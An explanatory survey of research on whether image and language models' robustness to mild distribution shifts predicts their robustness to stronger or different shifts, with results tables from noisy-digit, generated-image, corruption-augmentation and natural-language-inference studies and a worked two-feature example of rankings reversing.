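*Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of MNIST's handwritten digits, at ten levels. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The noise's standard deviation rises by 0.08 per level, from 0 at level 0 (the clean images) to 0.8 at level 10.

They trained networks on levels 0 and 1 only, using either plain training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, or one of more than 20 algorithms designed to help models generalise to new sources of data. For each algorithm they trained 20 versions with different starting weights and settings, picked the three most accurate at level 4, and tested those three at levels 5 and 6. The table shows five of the nine methods for which they give these results.

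| Training method | Small network: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

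The plainly trained ResNet-50 was 97.4% accurate at level 4 but 54.8% accurate at level 6. Guessing would give about 10%. A developer who tested the network only at level 4 would have had little reason to expect this drop. Lost information cannot explain most of it, because the same network trained with spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, still got 76.5% right at level 6.

The ranking of the methods changed less than their accuracies did. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between accuracy at level 4 and at level 6 was 0.93 for the small network and about 0.80 for ResNet-50. Choosing among the top methods by their level 4 accuracy can still lead to much lower accuracy at level 6. With the small network, CAD was 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at level 4 but 10.6 points behind it at level 6.

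The choice of network changed the ranking of the methods much more than the noise level did. Switching from the small network to ResNet-50 moved VREx from third to last of the nine methods and plain training from eighth to second. At level 4, the rank correlation between the two networks is about −0.5. A finding that one training method is more robust than another may therefore not hold for a different network, even at the same noise level.

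These figures cover only models chosen for their accuracy at level 4. Li and colleagues also picked the five best models at each level, from all the algorithms, and compared them across the whole series. The models that were best under mild noise were often much worse than others under strong noise. The researchers found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10 photographs made darker and grainier to imitate low light. Larger networks reduced the differences at the strongest noise levels but did not remove them. Adding more noise levels to the training data also helped, though slowly.

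To look for a cause, they highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced two of the networks, one trained with plain training, the worst method at level 10, and one with CAD, the best. Both were very accurate on clean digits. The plainly trained network relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while the CAD network relied more on the overall shape of the digit. A difference of this kind would be enough to reverse a ranking, though a few highlighted images don't prove that it did.

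### How a ranking reverses

This can happen in a model with two features and two equally common classes. The class means are ±2.5 on the first feature and ±1.5 on the second, and both features have a standard deviation of 1. A shift of size d adds independent noise with standard deviation d to the first feature and leaves the second unchanged.

Model A uses only the first feature. The noise raises that feature's variance from 1 to 1 + d², so

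accuracy of A = Φ(2.5/√(1 + d²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Model B uses only the second feature, so its accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, at every d. Model C uses both features and weights each by its class mean, which is the best weighting for the training data. Its accuracy is Φ(8.5/√(8.5 + 6.25d²)).

| Size of shift, d | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
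| 0 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 93.3% | 85.5% |

A and B are equally accurate when √(1 + d²) = 2.5/1.5, which gives d = 1.33. Model C is more accurate than B until d reaches about 1.94, and less accurate beyond that. Plain training tends to produce a model like C, because it uses whatever features reduce the training error.

A developer who compares A and B at d = 1 will choose A, but A makes fewer mistakes than B only when d is below 1.33. If inputs are split between d = 1 and d = 2, B makes fewer mistakes overall when more than about 30% are at d = 2.

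The mild test gives a warning, since A loses 3.2 points between d = 0 and d = 1 while B loses none. But A loses another 9.3 points between d = 1 and d = 2, so extending its earlier decline in a straight line would put the crossing at about d = 1.88, well beyond the true value. Testing at the largest shift likely in use is safer.

The models' ranking would never change if the shift reduced every model's signal-to-noise ratio by the same proportion, as in the derivation of the accuracy line.

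### Snow, paintings and cartoons

Noise is easy to grade but is not a very realistic shift. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to make graded versions of more natural ones. For each pairing of an ImageNet class with a shift, such as heavy snow or a painting style, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the generated picture in that direction. The generator's weights then become

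θ + s × θ_shift,

so raising s makes the snow heavier while the object stays much the same. They made 14 shifts at five strengths for 100 classes and tested more than 40 classifiers.

The models ranked in the same order at every strength of the cartoon style, but their order changed with the strength of the painting style. A standard Vision Transformer did better than the other models when the painting style was weak and worse when it was strong. Dünkel and colleagues rank the models by how much accuracy they lose, so a change in order does not necessarily mean a different model has become the most accurate.

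They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures built up gradually as snow got heavier. Under the cartoon style, most failures came at a strength of about 1.5, perhaps because classifiers suddenly began predicting "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. The painting style affected two modern networks differently, as failures rose gradually for DeiT3 but jumped at a strength of 1.5 for ConvNeXt.

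A test that uses only shifts too mild to reach such a jump may show no problem. In a separate experiment on ten classes of objects, a ResNet-50 stayed at around 95% accuracy under generated snow, rain and fog up to a strength of 1.5. Its accuracy began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog.

An image generator used to add snow to a scene may change other things too, because it learned what snowy scenes look like from its training data. A large shift can also turn the object into something else. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out images that no longer seemed to show the right class, and people who checked a sample of the remaining images judged about 1% of them to be wrong.

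### Does training on strong shifts protect against mild ones?

Li and colleagues tested whether training on the largest shift makes a network robust to shifts of every size. They trained networks on clean images plus images from one level of shift, then tested them at every level.

Networks trained on digits with strong Gaussian noise were generally robust to all the milder noise levels too. But when digits were rotated in steps of 10 degrees up to 80, networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits were not reliably accurate at the angles between. At the smallest angles, they could even do worse than networks trained only on upright digits.

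For the low-light photographs, training on clean and level 5 images protected against milder levels, but training on clean and level 10 images significantly lowered accuracy under mild shifts. It also lowered accuracy on clean photographs. The pattern was the same for digits with a different kind of noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

One possible explanation is that a network that can find a digit in heavy noise can use the same features in light noise, while features that suit upright digits and digits on their side may not suit a digit at 30 degrees. Having fewer upright digits to train on may also explain some of the harm, but probably little. Li and colleagues divided the same 60,000 digit images between the training levels, so a network trained on two levels still had 30,000 upright digits, half as many as one trained on upright digits alone.

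Algorithms designed for generalisation helped somewhat with rotation but hardly at all with the other two shifts. So for some shifts, a model may need training data at each shift size it has to handle.

### CLIP and noisy digits

Li and colleagues found that even mild noise in images of digits can sharply reduce the accuracy of CLIP, which was pretrained on a huge collection of web images. They froze CLIP's weights, trained a simple classifier on its features using clean digits, and compared it with a network trained from scratch. With the ResNet-50 design, the two were about equally accurate on clean digits, but at level 1, the mildest noise, CLIP was more than 40 percentage points less accurate. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was also much more sensitive to the noise than the network trained from scratch.

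Under rotation, however, the pretrained networks were only slightly worse than those trained from scratch when the rotation was mild or moderate, and much better when it was strong. Li and colleagues suggest that rotated objects are common in pretraining data and Gaussian noise is very rare. *LAION-C*, by contrast, treats noise as among the distortions common on the web. Both could be right, since the web may have many grainy photographs but few handwritten digits covered in artificial noise.

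They also tested photographs of 15 kinds of bird from ImageNet, with added noise or reduced resolution. ImageNet-pretrained networks were generally more robust than CLIP, and their lead grew with the size of the shift. This comparison favours the ImageNet networks, which had learned those 15 classes in pretraining. The test sets were also small, with 750 images at each level.

The comparison on digits also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the network trained from scratch could adjust all of its weights to digits, while CLIP could adjust only a final layer. Training the final layer on level 1 images as well as clean ones sometimes made the pretrained networks much more robust, so their features evidently contained useful information that a classifier trained only on clean digits had not used.

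### Corruptions of a different kind

Robustness can also fail to carry over when the new shift is no harder than the old one but looks different. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. Researchers usually leave ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions out of their augmentations, but Mintun and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because other augmentations can resemble those corruptions. For example, several shifted copies of a photograph laid over each other look much like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays do well on motion blur.

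They measured this similarity with a trained network. Let f(t) be the average change in the network's features when an alteration t is applied to a sample of images. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is then

min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖,

where the minimum is over many random alterations a that the method can produce, and E is an average over random versions of the corruption. They use the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network needs to see something similar only occasionally. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and another corruption, impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

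The measure was tested on 512 networks, each trained with a different combination of nine simple alterations of CIFAR-10 images, such as shifts and colour changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that networks trained on alterations similar to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

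They then made a second version of ImageNet-C, using the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like the originals. They set the severity so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error on both versions. The last two columns of the table show how much each augmentation method reduced the error, in percentage points.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Reduction, ImageNet-C | Reduction, new corruptions |
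|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was 4.2 points better on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, so it closely resembles the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C but few other corruptions. AugMix combines many kinds of alteration and kept more than half of its benefit on the new ones.

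The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. Five other models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error. The old results were also far from useless, because the rank correlation between the two columns of errors is 0.88 and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix was best on both. (The last three methods in the table used different training settings, so comparing them with the others is less reliable.)

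A slightly different choice of corruptions could have changed the conclusions, though. If the new set had left out two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues compare the list of corruptions to a test set with only 15 examples. They recommend choosing methods with one set of corruptions and keeping a dissimilar set for the final test.

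### Partial correlation

Two test sets can appear to measure the same kind of robustness just because good models do well on both. Partial correlation removes this common influence. A researcher predicts each OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, subtracts the prediction, and correlates what is left over:

ρ = corr(e₁, e₂), where e = OOD accuracy − accuracy predicted from ID accuracy.

Each leftover e is a form of effective robustness, so ρ measures whether models that do better than expected on one test set also tend to do so on the other.

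Suppose someone saves four versions of a model during training:

| Version | ID accuracy | Set 1 | Predicted | e₁ | Set 2 | Predicted | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 50% | +2 | 44% | 45% | −1 |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 60% | −2 | 56% | 55% | +1 |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 70% | −2 | 66% | 65% | +1 |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 80% | +2 | 74% | 75% | −1 |

The correlation between accuracy on the two test sets is 0.96, because both rise with ID accuracy. The partial correlation, controlling for ID accuracy, is −1, because every version that does better than predicted on one set does worse than predicted on the other. If two models have the same ID accuracy, the 0.96 correlation is no reason to expect the one that does better on set 1 to do better on set 2.

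Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation in their tests of natural language inference. They trained four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo 2 on SNLI or MNLI, and measured ID accuracy and accuracy on the seven other test sets at many points during training. They predicted OOD accuracy with a flexible curve, though a straight line gave similar results.

The partial correlations between test sets showed no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger as models grew, and changing the training set from SNLI to MNLI made no consistent difference. Raw accuracy could also differ widely between test sets. The largest OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing.

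The study covers one task, at most 128 training examples per run and models with up to 32 billion parameters, the newest released in March 2025. It also compares versions of a model from the same training run, while developers usually compare different models. If those versions differ little after the adjustment for ID accuracy, much of the remaining difference will be noise, which alone could produce correlations with no pattern.

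The table gives rank correlations across the seven models between published accuracy on the other large dataset, which is the nearest shift, and published accuracy on the remaining test sets.

| Test set | What it contains | Trained on SNLI: correlation with MNLI | Trained on MNLI: correlation with SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | sentences mostly from news | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
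| HANS | pairs that catch reliance on shared words | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| ANLI | pairs that people wrote to fool models | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| PAWS | sentences with the same words but often different meanings | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| WNLI | pronoun puzzles | −0.25 | −0.36 |

Seven models is a small sample, and the OPT models score close to 50% on PAWS and WNLI, so their order on those sets is mostly chance. Even so, accuracy on the nearest set predicted the models' ranking fairly well on ordinary text from a new source, but mostly poorly on sets built to defeat models or the shortcuts they rely on.

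Accuracy on the nearest set predicts RTE accuracy no better than ID accuracy does. For models trained on SNLI, ID accuracy and MNLI accuracy both have a rank correlation of 0.86 with RTE accuracy. For models trained on MNLI, ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.96, which is higher than that of SNLI accuracy.

### When near results carry over

Two of the more recent studies include cases where near results predicted far ones, and in both the shift grew but stayed the same in kind. These cases are the cartoon style in *CNS-Bench* and the engineering ladder of Lawal and colleagues. On the ladder, across the 11 methods that always give an answer, average coverage (the share of true values inside the predicted 95% ranges) under soft shift has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with coverage under hard shift. The correlation between ID coverage and hard-shift coverage is about 0.57, so the near test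 was a better predictor than the ID test.

This partly measures how cautious the methods are. The method with the best share under both shifts, a version of Gaussian process regression, also gave the widest ranges under hard shift. When Lawal and colleagues used a score that penalises both width and misses, they could not detect a consistent ranking of methods at any step.

Lawal and colleagues tuned eight methods using only data from the source domain, then checked whether the settings that helped most there also helped most under a soft shift and a hard one. The benefits of tuning carried over to the soft shift but not the hard one. Each step had 280 comparisons, though these came from only seven datasets.

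| Test data | Rank correlation with the gain on source data | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, the average benefit is almost zero, but individual effects are large in both directions. Using source data to choose a different similarity formula made one method's score 419% worse on the ship-turbine data and 60% better on the heating data. In most of these datasets, the hard test data lie outside the training range, so the source data cannot show which settings will suit them.

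Robustness to a mild shift can predict robustness to a larger one only if the size of a shift is measured by its effect on performance. A shift that is larger by a statistical distance may not be more harmful, as Bishi and colleagues found with traffic forecasts.

Results vary more when the kind of shift changes as well as its size. The methods Mintun and colleagues tested mostly kept their ranking on dissimilar corruptions, but Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its benefit. In FRAMES-VQA, the best fine-tuning method on near questions was not the best on far ones. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to computed corruptions only weakly predicted robustness on new photographs. Yu and colleagues found that one method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data became less reliable as corruptions grew more severe.

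How well near results predict far results also depends on the range of models compared. In the noisy-digit results for the small network, the rank correlation between levels 4 and 6 is 0.93 across all nine training methods, but 0.6 among the four that were best at level 4. Near results are good for identifying models that will do badly, but less good for choosing between the leaders, which is usually the choice a developer has to make.

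Controlling for ID accuracy often removes much of what remains. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares models that learned from images without labels. Their ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, sketches and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. These figures limit how well ImageNet-V2 could predict the farther sets. If r₁ is the correlation between ID and near accuracy and r₂ the correlation between ID and far accuracy, the correlation between near and far accuracy must lie within

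r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

For r₁ = 0.99 and r₂ = 0.6, this gives a range of 0.48 to 0.71. Even in the best case, ImageNet-V2 would be only a slightly better predictor of performance on sketches than the original ImageNet test set.

A near test is more useful when the models have similar ID accuracy. Plain training and CAD were both highly accurate on clean digits, but at noise level 4 the small network got 77.8% right with plain training and 94.1% with CAD. CAD also did better at level 6, although the level 4 scores did not predict how much accuracy both would lose.
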